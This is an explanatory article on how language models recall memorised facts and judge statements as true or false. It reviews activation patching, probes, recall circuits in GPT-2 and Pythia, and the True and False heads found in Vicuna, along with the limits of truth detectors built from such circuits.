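# How language models judge truth and recall memorised answers, and the limits of truth detectors built from their circuits

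## Stating a fact, judging a statement, and the tools for studying both

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A trained model can use the fact that Paris is in France in two ways. Given the words "Paris is in", it can continue with "France". This is recall, in which the model produces an answer from associations that training has stored in its weights. Given the statement "Paris is in Germany" and a question about whether it is true, the model can answer "no". This is judging, in which the model classifies a statement already in its input as true or false.

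Researchers have found parts of language models whose activity differs between true and false statements. If those parts respond to truth itself, they could be used as truth detectors, to flag a model's false answers or help correct them. Whether they do respond to truth depends partly on how recalling a fact relates to judging a statement, and a model that can do one may not be able to do the other.

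Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models could judge a proposed cure before they could name the cure themselves. When the training sentences switched to a new answer, the models generated only the new one but still accepted the old one as well. This may be partly because judging requires only a choice between "yes" and "no", while recall requires picking a name from the whole vocabulary. Larger models also have trouble with recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia when the prompt repeated the original context. When the models answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts across differently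 worded questions. Reversing the direction of the questions made recall worse but did not make the models worse at choosing the right answer from a list.

Further training can also create a gap between stating facts and judging statements. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), training a model on one specialist domain cut its score on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, from 65.03 to 43.95, while its multiple-choice scores held steady. Those scores come from different questions, so they are weaker evidence than a test of the same fact in both forms. Judging can also be harder than answering. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied small models that can do simple sums but struggle to spot wrong ones.

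### Inside the model

Take the prompt "Paris is in" and treat each word as one token. At each of the three positions the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads these vectors and adds to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update for a standard layer as a sum:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

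Because layers only add to the vector, the final vector is the starting vector plus what each component added (leaving aside a rescaling step). This lets researchers trace the model's output back to individual components.

An attention head copies information between positions. The head computes a query vector from the residual stream at "in" and a key vector at every position. It multiplies the query with each key, scales the results, and turns them into attention weights that add up to 1. If "Paris" has the key that best matches the query, it might get a weight of 0.8, and the other two words would share the remaining 0.2. The head then uses these weights to mix information from the three positions, mostly from "Paris" in this example, and adds the result to the vector at "in", where the model predicts the next word.

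In a standard language model, attention heads use information only from the current position and earlier ones. In "Paris is in Germany", the model therefore can't combine information about the city and the country before "Germany", so it can judge the statement only at that position or later.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) in each layer transforms the vector at each position separately. At "Paris" it can add information that the model learned to associate with the name during training, such as the country, but at "in" it can use information about Paris only if an attention head has already copied it there. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

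A circuit is a small set of heads, MLPs and connections that causally accounts for one behaviour, such as completing "Paris is in".

### Patching, ablation and faithfulness

To find a circuit, researchers interfere with the model while it runs. In activation patching, they replace a component's activation with its value from another input and see how the output changes. Bertolazzi and colleagues describe the method as three runs. In the clean run, the model processes "Paris is in" and researchers save its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes a prompt with a different answer, such as "Berlin is in". In the patched run, the model processes "Berlin is in" again, but they overwrite one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

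The numbers in this example are invented:

| Run | Logit of "France" | Logit of "Germany" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: "Paris is in" | 12.0 | 7.0 | +5.0 |
| Corrupted: "Berlin is in" | 7.0 | 11.0 | −4.0 |
| Patched, head A | 10.0 | 7.7 | +2.3 |
| Patched, head B | 7.1 | 10.9 | −3.8 |

The clean and corrupted runs are 9 points apart. Patching head A recovers 6.3 of those points, or 70% of the gap, while patching head B recovers 2%. Head A therefore carries information that distinguishes Paris from Berlin and affects the answer. The same procedure works for studying how a model judges statements, by comparing "Paris is in Germany" with "Paris is in France" and measuring the logits of "yes" and "no".

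The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. The two tests can disagree. For example, if two heads carry the same information and either is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one changes nothing, although restoring either would repair the answer. Some models also have backup heads, which take over when another head fails and so make that head look less important than it is.

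A patch can only find components that process the difference between the two prompts. Swapping Paris for Berlin misses the components that make the model answer with a country, because both prompts call for one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, found that the choice of metric and corruption method can also change the result.

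Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or replacing it with an average. It needs a control, because damage almost anywhere may make a model worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that removing ten heads lowers accuracy on true-or-false questions from 90% to 60%. If removing random sets of ten heads leaves accuracy at 88%, the chosen ten probably matter more than most for this task, but if it also lowers accuracy to 60%, they don't. Barez and colleagues recommend this comparison with random sets of the same size.

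A faithful circuit reproduces the behaviour of the full model. To measure this, researchers leave the circuit unchanged, replace the activations everywhere else with those from a corrupted run, and check how much of the original behaviour remains. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the smallest circuits that scored between 99% and 101% on their templates. Barez and colleagues, however, say circuits usually explain 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. A perfect score applies only to the kind of prompt tested, so a circuit that is faithful on "Paris is in" may fail on "The country where you find Paris is".

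### Probes, and information the model does not use

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label, such as true or false, from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight and adds up the results. If the probe separates true statements from false ones, its weights define a truth direction in activation space.

Detectors are usually evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case (for a truth probe, a true statement) scores above a random negative one (a false statement). An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A probe with an AUROC far below 0.5 still carries information about truth, but it tends to rank false statements above true ones. Jayabahu (2026) notes in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that changing the sign of a probe's scores turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9.

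A good probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Researchers train the probe after the model is finished, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect a main limitation of the method. The vector at "Germany" might clearly encode that the statement is false without any later layer using that information.

A probe can read information that does not affect a model's prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the positions of the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped the prediction, though probes found little there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that many of the features a probe relies on are readouts that do not drive the behaviour.

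Showing that a model uses a truth direction requires an intervention that changes the model's output. One option is to erase the direction from the activations and see whether the model's answers get worse. If they do, and erasing a random direction does no such harm, the model was probably using the information the direction carried. If the answers don't get worse, the result is ambiguous, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Even when an intervention shows that a head matters, the head may matter because it carries grammar or the topic rather than truth, and patching alone can't distinguish these cases. A convincing case for a truth circuit therefore also needs evidence about what its components carry.

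### Four things a truth detector might track

A detector that gives "Paris is in France" a high score could be responding to any of four properties: the sentence is true, the model would say it itself, the model's weights strongly associate the two names, or the sentence is short and affirmative. The last is an example of a surface regularity, meaning a feature of wording or format that goes along with truth in a dataset. Jayabahu makes the general point that when two labels agree on every training example, you can't tell from the training data which of them a probe has learned. Telling them apart requires examples where the labels disagree.

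Each pair needs its own kind of case:

| Pair | Statements to compare | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Truth and the model's own answer | A wrong answer that the model endorses; a right answer that it rejects | A truth detector scores the right answer higher, an own-answer detector the wrong one |
| Truth and association | "Sydney is the capital of Australia"; a true statement about an obscure village | A truth detector favours the village, an association detector Sydney |
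| Truth and surface regularity | "Paris is not in Germany"; "Paris is not in France" | A truth detector separates them; a detector of the word "not" scores them alike |
| Own answer and association | Sydney and Canberra as capital, in a model that answers "Canberra" but has the stronger association with Sydney | An own-answer detector favours Canberra, an association detector Sydney |
| Own answer and surface regularity | Two statements in the same wording, of which the model endorses one; then the endorsed one in new wording | An own-answer detector reacts to the change of fact, a surface detector to the change of wording |
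| Association and surface regularity | "Paris is in Germany"; "Paris is in Mongolia"; "Germany contains Paris" | An association detector reacts to Mongolia, a surface detector to the new wording |

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested whether probes track truth or the model's own view in four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Directions fitted to correct and incorrect answers often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Lu defines the model's view as what it endorses when asked, but a model can endorse an answer that it would not have produced.

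Association is hard to separate from the rest because they usually occur together. In Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, found that attention to the name in a question correlated with the person's popularity, the model's confidence and the correctness of its answer. The probability of an answer is also an imperfect measure of what the model takes to be correct. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, point out that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be right, but a model will favour the more common phrase. They correct for this by also measuring how probable a response is when the prompt requests a wrong answer. For the capital of Australia, "Sydney" would presumably score well on both prompts, which would show that it is only a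 strong association.

A surface regularity can be as simple as the presence of the word "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth probes on early layers mostly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. Passing the negation test rules out only that regularity, and a dataset may contain others that nobody has thought to vary.

### Supplied statements and the model's own answers

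The statement a model judges may come from outside, as when a user writes "Paris is in Germany", or it may be the model's own earlier answer. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) measures how often models agree with their own answers. The model answers a question, then is asked in a new prompt whether that answer is correct. It counts as consistent if it says yes, even when the answer is wrong.

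*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. On average, 14 open models without special training in reasoning reached the right answer only about a third as often when the error was in their own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, so the models were able to correct these errors. The errors were planted, however, and the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of their own natural mistakes when those appeared in a user's message.

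A model's own mistakes are probably harder to detect because the model assigned them enough probability to generate them. Davidson and colleagues note that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London", and its own errors will tend to be plausible ones like "London". A detector that does well on supplied statements therefore needs a separate test on answers the model generated.

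## How a model recalls a memorised answer

In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is "Beats Music", the relation is "is owned by", and the attribute the model should supply is "Apple". To recall the attribute, the model has to combine the subject with the relation. Most of what researchers know about this process comes from work in 2022–2024 on GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia. These are open models with at most 7 billion parameters, and they are far weaker than today's models. A few studies from 2025 have checked some of these findings on newer models of similar size.

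### Three steps from subject to answer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) that matter most for recall. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the vectors for the subject. Then they restored the original activations one at a time, a form of activation patching called causal tracing. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token seemed to come from the MLPs, since restoring an MLP's output there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

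Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them at the subject's last token. To test this, they rewrote the weights of a single MLP layer to insert a new fact, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Later work weakened this evidence by changing facts just as well through edits to layers where causal tracing had not located them.

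In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how the information gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters), each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. They describe three steps, illustrated here with the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", with each word treated as one token.

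First, the MLPs in the early and middle layers add information associated with Beats Music to the vector at "Music", the last token of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, for example, part of the MLP in layer 20 adds a vector whose closest words include "Technology", "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS". The vector at "Music" can't depend on the words that come after it, so the model retrieves these associations before it has any information about the question.

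In the second step, attention copies information about the relation to "by", the last token of the prompt. The word "owned" affects the prediction only in the first few layers. After that, the vector at "by" seems to contain the information from "owned" that the model uses.

In the third step, attention heads in the upper layers read from "Music" and write "Apple" to the vector at "by". Some heads hold the association in their own weights. For example, Geva and colleagues found a head in layer 37 whose weights map "iPod" to "Apple".

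They tested each step by blocking it. For the first step, they measured the share of the 50 words closest to the subject's vector that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs lowered this share by about 88%, while switching off attention lowered it by less than 30%. For the other two steps, they stopped the last token from attending to parts of the prompt. Blocking the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%. Blocking the relation had its effect in earlier layers than blocking the subject, which fits the proposed order. Part of the drop from blocking the subject is an artefact, because these models do badly whenever the first token of a prompt is blocked. When the last token could still attend to the first one, blocking the subject lowered the probability by at most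 40%.

The heads also select the right answer from the subject's associations, rather than just copying the most prominent one. Before extraction, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words closest to the subject's vector, and the attention output ranked it first. Geva and colleagues saw this for 68% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 77% in GPT-J. For the rest, the model reached the right answer another way, sometimes through the MLPs at the last token.

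Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced the process in more detail for one kind of fact, the sports that 1,500 athletes play, in Pythia-2.8B. A first name or a surname is rarely enough to identify an athlete, so the first two layers combine the parts of the name at its last token. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then retrieve the sport, and a few attention heads, mainly one in layer 16, read it out. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a simple classifier built from that head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The sport was also fairly easy to read when the prompt contained only the athlete's name, which supports the idea that models retrieve facts about a subject before they process what the prompt asks.

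### Newer models

The role of the MLPs may depend on the model family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, using 100 facts for each. Their main results come from models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2, restoring early MLPs did most to recover the answer, as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen 2.5 and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention did more than restoring early MLPs.

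The result for Qwen is less certain than the one for GPT-2, because a second test did not support it. Choe and colleagues corrupted only the early attention output, leaving the rest of the vector clean, and the effect on the answer hardly changed. They argue that this test doesn't fully remove the influence of attention, and they got the expected result with a third method, which sets the output of five layers at a time to zero. But that method measures how many subject-related words the model produces, not whether it answers correctly. These tests probably show that early attention matters more in Qwen than in GPT-2, but not that Qwen stores its facts there.

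The components involved can also change during training. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) followed OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through 40 training snapshots. The number of attention heads that contributed to recall grew from 113 to 423, out of 1,024. The heads that contributed only to particular facts changed the most. The sets of such heads in the last snapshot (838 billion training tokens) and the finished model (about 2.7 trillion) had an overlap of only 0.2, where 1 would mean identical sets. The MLPs were more stable. A label such as "the head that recalls sports" may therefore apply only to one version of a model.

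### Recall as a sum of votes

In the three-step account, the last token uses the relation to pick the right attribute from everything the model has retrieved about the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less selective process. They calculated how much each component directly raised or lowered the logit of each possible answer. These contributions work like votes, and the answer with the highest total wins. They studied 106 prompts in Pythia-2.8B, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and divided the most important attention heads into three groups:

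- Subject heads read mainly from the subject and promote its attributes. For the Colosseum, these include "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads read mainly from the relation and promote answers of the right type, such as "Italy", "Spain" and other countries. They promote much the same countries whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads read from both, and tend to favour the right answer.

The MLPs at the last token behave like relation heads, promoting many answers of the right type. Among the components that raised the right answer's logit, subject heads contributed 18% of the increase, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. Removing the direct contribution of any one group made the model's predictions worse for all eight relations reported.

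Subject heads often promote attributes that have nothing to do with the question. One promotes "basketball" for the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of cases, all involving countries, in which the relation controlled how strongly a subject head attended to the subject. This explains some odd runners-up in the model's predictions. For the Eiffel Tower's country, the model ranked "France" first, followed by "Belgium", which is a country but the wrong one, and "Paris", which is the tower's city.

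A small example shows how such votes can still produce the right answer. The numbers are invented, and the prompt is "Paris is in the country of":

| Votes from | France | Germany | Seine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Mixed heads | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| MLPs | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 |

On their own, the subject heads would produce "Seine" and the relation heads "Germany". "France" scores highest overall because every group adds to its logit. The model converts logits to probabilities with an exponential function, so a lead of four points is large. If these were the only three options, "France" would have a probability of about 98%.

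The same process can go wrong if a wrong answer is the right type and also has a strong association with the subject. Here are invented votes for "Australia has the capital city of":

| Votes from | Canberra | Sydney | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mixed heads | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| MLPs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 6 |

The mixed heads give "Canberra" one point more than "Sydney", but the subject heads give "Sydney" three points more than "Canberra". "Sydney" therefore leads by two points, and the model would give that answer with a probability of about 88%. No step in this process checks whether the winning answer is true. A model may also contain information that Sydney is not the capital, but that information would affect the answer only by changing the points each city receives. This example extrapolates from the experiments, because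 Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten.

Chughtai and colleagues suggest that their findings may partly explain why models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023 as the "reversal curse". Learning that A is B strengthens the components that retrieve B at the position of A, but not those that would have to retrieve A from B.

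The boundaries between the groups are somewhat arbitrary. A head counts as a subject head if it contributes more than ten times as much through the subject as through the relation, and as a relation head if the reverse is true. The account also fits the larger Pythia-6.9B less well, because some of its relation heads did favour the right answer. One promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation. It stopped doing so when the researchers blocked attention from the relation to the subject, so other heads had probably already copied facts about the athlete to the relation tokens. Larger models may therefore combine the subject and the relation earlier, and depend less on a simple sum at the end.

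### When the prompt contradicts memory

When a prompt contains a false answer as well as a question, the model can either recall the fact or copy from the prompt. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested this by telling models, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then asking for the capital of Poland. They combined 248 countries with the capitals of other countries to make about 63,000 prompts. Models gave the memorised answer more often when the country or the false capital was common in the training data. Among models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, larger ones relied more on memory.

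In Pythia-1.4B, Yu and colleagues identified a "memory head", which promotes the memorised capital, and an "in-context head", which promotes the capital given in the prompt. They then multiplied the output of one head at a time by a constant. Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 made it suppress the memorised capital instead of promoting it. This raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and lowered the share of memorised answers from 43% to 4%.

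Making the model more factual was much harder. Strengthening the memory head raised memorised answers only to about 50%, perhaps because much of the relevant information comes from the MLPs. The head's weights mostly promote geographical words, and Yu and colleagues conclude that it carries geographical information rather than an abstract "truthfulness" direction. When they applied the same changes to CounterFact, a dataset of many kinds of facts, the model gave fewer memorised answers, fewer answers from the prompt, and more that were neither.

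Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied the same conflict on a wider range of facts, with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They used 10,000 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and Pythia-6.9B, and kept only facts that the model got right without the false statement. GPT-2 small repeated the prompt's false answer in 96% of cases and gave the true answer in 4%. Pythia-6.9B gave the true answer in 30%.

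In GPT-2 small, several heads in layers 9 and 10 attend to "Google" and copy it to the end of the prompt. Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 make "Apple" more likely, mainly by lowering the logit of "Google". They also attend to "Google", although Ortu and colleagues expected them to read from "iPhone". For example, if "Google" has a logit of 15 and "Apple" has 13, a head that lowers "Google" by 3 puts "Apple" ahead by 13 to 12 without raising the logit of "Apple". Removing both heads cut GPT-2 small's true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

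Strengthening the heads had the opposite effect. Ortu and colleagues increased these two heads' attention from the end of the prompt to the false answer fivefold, and did the same for three similar heads in Pythia-6.9B. Both models then gave the true answer in about 50% of cases. That is a large effect for a change to two or three attention weights, but it does not establish that these heads detect falsehoods and suppress them.

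### Suppressing falsehoods, or suppressing copies

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated these experiments on the same two models and confirmed most of the results. In GPT-2 small, multiplying the attention weights by five raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,032 out of 10,000, and multiplying them by ten raised it to 5,274. At 100, the model broke down and gave only 70 true answers. The heads also had an effect when the researchers replaced "Redefine" with phrases such as "This is true", or changed the structure of the sentences. The effect depends on these particular heads, since strengthening random heads from the same layers by up to ten times mostly left the model repeating the false answer.

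To find out what the heads suppress, Campregher and colleagues replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads should make little difference here if they suppress only falsehoods, but should make the model give the right answer less often if they suppress copying in general.

The model did give the right answer less often. In GPT-2 small, right answers fell below 90% when the researchers multiplied the attention weights by five, and below 70% when they multiplied them by ten. In Pythia-6.9B, right answers also fell below 70% at ten, and the wrong answers were mostly words like "the" and "also". The heads that Ortu and colleagues found therefore lower the logit of whatever the prompt has just stated, true or false. This looked like a preference for truth in the original experiment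 only because every statement in the prompts was false. These results don't show whether models use any of the same heads when they judge a statement.

The higher share of true answers doesn't always reflect recall either. In 62% of the prompts for GPT-2 small, the right answer was part of the subject's name, as in "Apple A5 is developed by". With the attention weights multiplied by ten, the model gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but to only 23% of the others. For 45% of the others, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one. Much of the improvement in GPT-2 small may have come from copying a different word in the prompt. Pythia-6.9B depended less on such hints, but when the subject didn't contain the answer, the intervention raised its share of true answers only from about 30% to 40%.

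The heads' effects also vary with the kind of answer. In Pythia-6.9B, one head in layer 24 favours the copied answer when the question is about a location and the true one when it is about a language. Its average effect over the whole dataset is close to zero, so a search based on averages would miss it. The effects varied less in GPT-2 small. Campregher and colleagues suggest that heads become more specialised as models grow, but they could not confirm this because they studied only two models, from different families.

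## True heads and False heads, a circuit that judges statements

The heads that seemed to suppress falsehoods in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B also suppressed true statements, so they probably weren't distinguishing true from false. Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report better candidates in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*. They traced how Vicuna-33B, a 33-billion-parameter Llama model with extra training on conversations, decides whether a statement is true. Some attention heads, which they call True heads, became active on true statements, and others, called False heads, became active on false ones. In their view, these heads "definitely represent the abstract notion of true and false" in the tasks they studied.

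### Tasks with linked pairs

Ni and colleagues wanted tasks simple enough to trace inside a model but hard enough that models still made mistakes. Their benchmark, Generalized Associative Recall (GAR), combines two standard tasks. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "H 1 C 4 M 7", then reads "C" again and has to produce "4". In knowledge recall, it completes "A dog is a kind of" with "animal". A GAR prompt combining the two is "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of". The model has to find Mary's item in the prompt, then use stored knowledge to get from "dog" to "animal".

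Each task has a generation form, in which the model supplies the last word, and a classification form, in which it judges a complete statement. One classification example gives the facts that Tom has a car, Lisa has a piano and John has a sweater, followed by the question "The one who has car is Lisa?" The correct answer is "No".

You can check this statement by starting at "car" in the question and going back to "car" in the first sentence, which links the car to Tom. If "Tom" were also in the question, you could go from the first "Tom" to the second, then follow the question back to "car", where you started. Ni and colleagues call this closed path a relational loop. The question has "Lisa" instead, so the path breaks between "Tom" and "Lisa", and the statement is false.

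Two of the links in a loop are local and connect words within a sentence, such as an owner and an item. The other two connect words that are far apart. These words may be copies of each other, like "car" and "car", or linking them may require some knowledge, as with "dog" and "animal" or "Beijing" and "China".

GAR has 384 tasks and 4,608 examples. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 averaged 71.5%, but scored below 40% on the hardest generation tasks, which contained "not" and two links that required knowledge. Ni and colleagues read 100 of Vicuna-33B's generation errors and found that 88 gave the category of the wrong item, such as "fruit" when the apple belonged to somebody else. Only six had nothing to do with any item in the prompt, so missing knowledge was rarely the problem. GAR therefore mostly tests whether a model can connect the right words, and heads that matter for GAR may specialise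 in that.

### From two pairs to "Yes" or "No"

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, and Vicuna-33B has 3,120 heads (60 layers with 52 heads each). Ni and colleagues therefore used attribution patching, a faster approximation that estimates the effects of many patches at once from how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation. They worked backwards from the output and chose by hand, at each step, whether to follow a head's queries, keys or values. They did this for eight tasks that the model usually got right, including three classification tasks.

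The statements in those three tasks follow the pattern "Tom has a kind of vehicle" rather than "The one who has car is Tom". Given the same three opening sentences as before, the model could process such a statement as follows.

A local head, which attends to grammatically linked words, first copies "Tom" to the vector at "car" in the first sentence. A relating head, which attends to words with a related meaning, then attends from "vehicle" to "car", so the vector at "vehicle" receives the pair Tom and car.

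Another relating head attends from the name in the statement to its earlier copy. An induction head, which attends to what came after an earlier copy of a word, adds the item. The name's vector now also holds the pair Tom and car if the name is "Tom", or Lisa and piano if it is "Lisa".

The True heads and False heads then compare the two pairs. They compute a query from the vector at "vehicle" and a key from the vector at the name.

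| | "Tom has a kind of vehicle" | "Lisa has a kind of vehicle" |
|---|---|---|
| Pair at "vehicle" | Tom, car | Tom, car |
| Pair at the name | Tom, car | Lisa, piano |
| Result | Match | Mismatch |
| Active heads | True heads | False heads |
| Answer | Yes | No |

The main True heads are 14.18 (layer 14, head 18) and 14.46, and the main False heads are 14.0 and 15.51. Attention weights depend on how well a query matches a key, which suggests how a head could detect that two pairs agree. It is less clear how a False head could give a high score to two pairs that differ, and Ni and colleagues do not resolve this.

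When a head in a Llama model has nothing in particular to attend to, it puts most of its weight on the first token of the prompt. Ni and colleagues therefore count a head as active if, at any position, its largest weight goes to another token, and they use the largest such weight as its activation value. In an invented example, a True head at "vehicle" might put a weight of 0.8 on "Tom" and 0.1 on the first token. If the statement had "Lisa" in place of "Tom", the head might put only 0.05 on "Lisa" and 0.9 on the first token.

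The heads write their result to the vector at "vehicle", where an MLP in layer 15 processes it. A later head copies the result to the end of the prompt, and an MLP in layer 36 uses it to raise the logit for "Yes" or "No".

Head 14.18 was part of the circuit in all three classification tasks, but 14.46 was part of it in only one. Two other heads of the same type, 14.1 and 15.30, also took part in some of these tasks, so the four named heads are only part of the circuit. Ni and colleagues left out minor branches and did not measure the circuit's faithfulness, so it's unclear how much of the model's judging it accounts for.

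### The same heads in generation

The True heads and False heads also matter when Vicuna-33B completes a sentence, but they don't check the word the model is about to produce.

Every generation prompt begins with a solved example, which might end "So Mary has a kind of animal". The True heads become active on this example because "Mary" and "animal" match the sentences before it. Other heads, in layers 11 to 16, carry the signal from the end of the example to the end of the new question, where it helps activate heads that read from the name in that question. Those heads help the model attend to the right item, such as "car", and a last group converts "car" into "vehicle".

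The True heads thus seem to signal to later parts of the model that the continuation should agree with the premises. They do this by evaluating the example. This part of the circuit does not check the model's own answer against the evidence before the model gives it.

The solved example can also contain a negation, as in "John has apple. Mary has dog. So Mary does not have apple". The False heads become active on such examples because they respond to the mismatch between "Mary" and "apple", even though the sentence as a whole is true. They then lead the model, through a different set of local heads, to an item that belongs to someone else.

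### Interventions on the heads

To test whether the heads affect the model's answers, Ni and colleagues had the model judge statements from three tasks. They activated the True heads and knocked out the False heads when the right answer was "Yes", and did the opposite when it was "No". They also found the corresponding heads in two smaller Vicuna models and treated them the same way. Average accuracy rose by 17 points in Vicuna-7B, 14 points in Vicuna-13B and 6 points in Vicuna-33B, which already judged most of these statements correctly.

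This is good evidence that the heads influence the verdict, because random damage would be unlikely to raise accuracy in three models. However, the researchers used the right answer to choose which heads to activate, so the gains don't amount to a method for making models more accurate. If they had activated the True heads for every statement, the model would presumably have accepted more true statements and more false ones. Strengthening whichever heads are already active would not require the answer, but Ni and colleagues report no such experiment.

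Ni and colleagues also tried the reverse on the 330 of 500 sampled classification examples that Vicuna-33B had judged correctly. They activated the wrong heads and knocked out the right ones. The model changed 63 of its 118 "Yes" answers and 68 of its 212 "No" answers, and its accuracy on these examples fell from 100% to 60%.

That drop is harder to interpret than the gains because the sample contained only correct answers, so any disturbance that changed the model's output would have lowered accuracy. Ni and colleagues report no comparison with random heads. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a later study of related circuits, compared removing the heads that several judging tasks share with removing the same number of random heads. It also found that in some models the shared circuit contained no attention heads. In Ni and colleagues' experiment,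 60% of Vicuna-33B's answers stayed correct after the reversal, so the model probably has other ways to reach a verdict, perhaps through the heads of the same type that the researchers did not alter.

Many of the model's errors seem to arise before the True heads and False heads act. Ni and colleagues forced the relating heads and induction heads to attend to the right tokens, which brought Vicuna-33B's classification accuracy close to that of Llama-3-70B, a model twice its size. In a milder version, they replaced each head's attention weights with those of the other head in the model that was closest to the right pattern. This helped less, but it shows that the model often has heads that attend to the right words but don't feed into the circuit. Both versions again require knowing the right tokens in advance.

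### Reading the heads on other datasets

Heads that represent truth should also be useful outside GAR. Ni and colleagues tested this on two existing datasets. They ran each example through Vicuna-33B, recorded the four heads' activation values, and trained a small neural network to predict "true" or "false" from those four numbers. Because they did not change the heads, this test, like any probe, can't show that the model uses the information.

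One of the datasets was Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI), which pairs premises with hypotheses. Ni and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the premise implies or contradicts the hypothesis. The classifier scored 87.07%, while Vicuna-33B itself scored 96.80% when it answered in words.

The other dataset contained short true and false statements that Marks and Tegmark (2023) published with *The Geometry of Truth*. On four of its subsets, the classifier averaged 85.63% and Vicuna-33B 89.69%.

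| Subset | Classifier on four heads | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 84.29% | 80.35% | 89.97% |
| Spanish words and their meanings | 96.61% | 97.18% | 98.02% |
| Facts about companies | 85.33% | 88.42% | 90.08% |
| CounterFact (many kinds of facts) | 76.27% | 72.97% | 80.70% |

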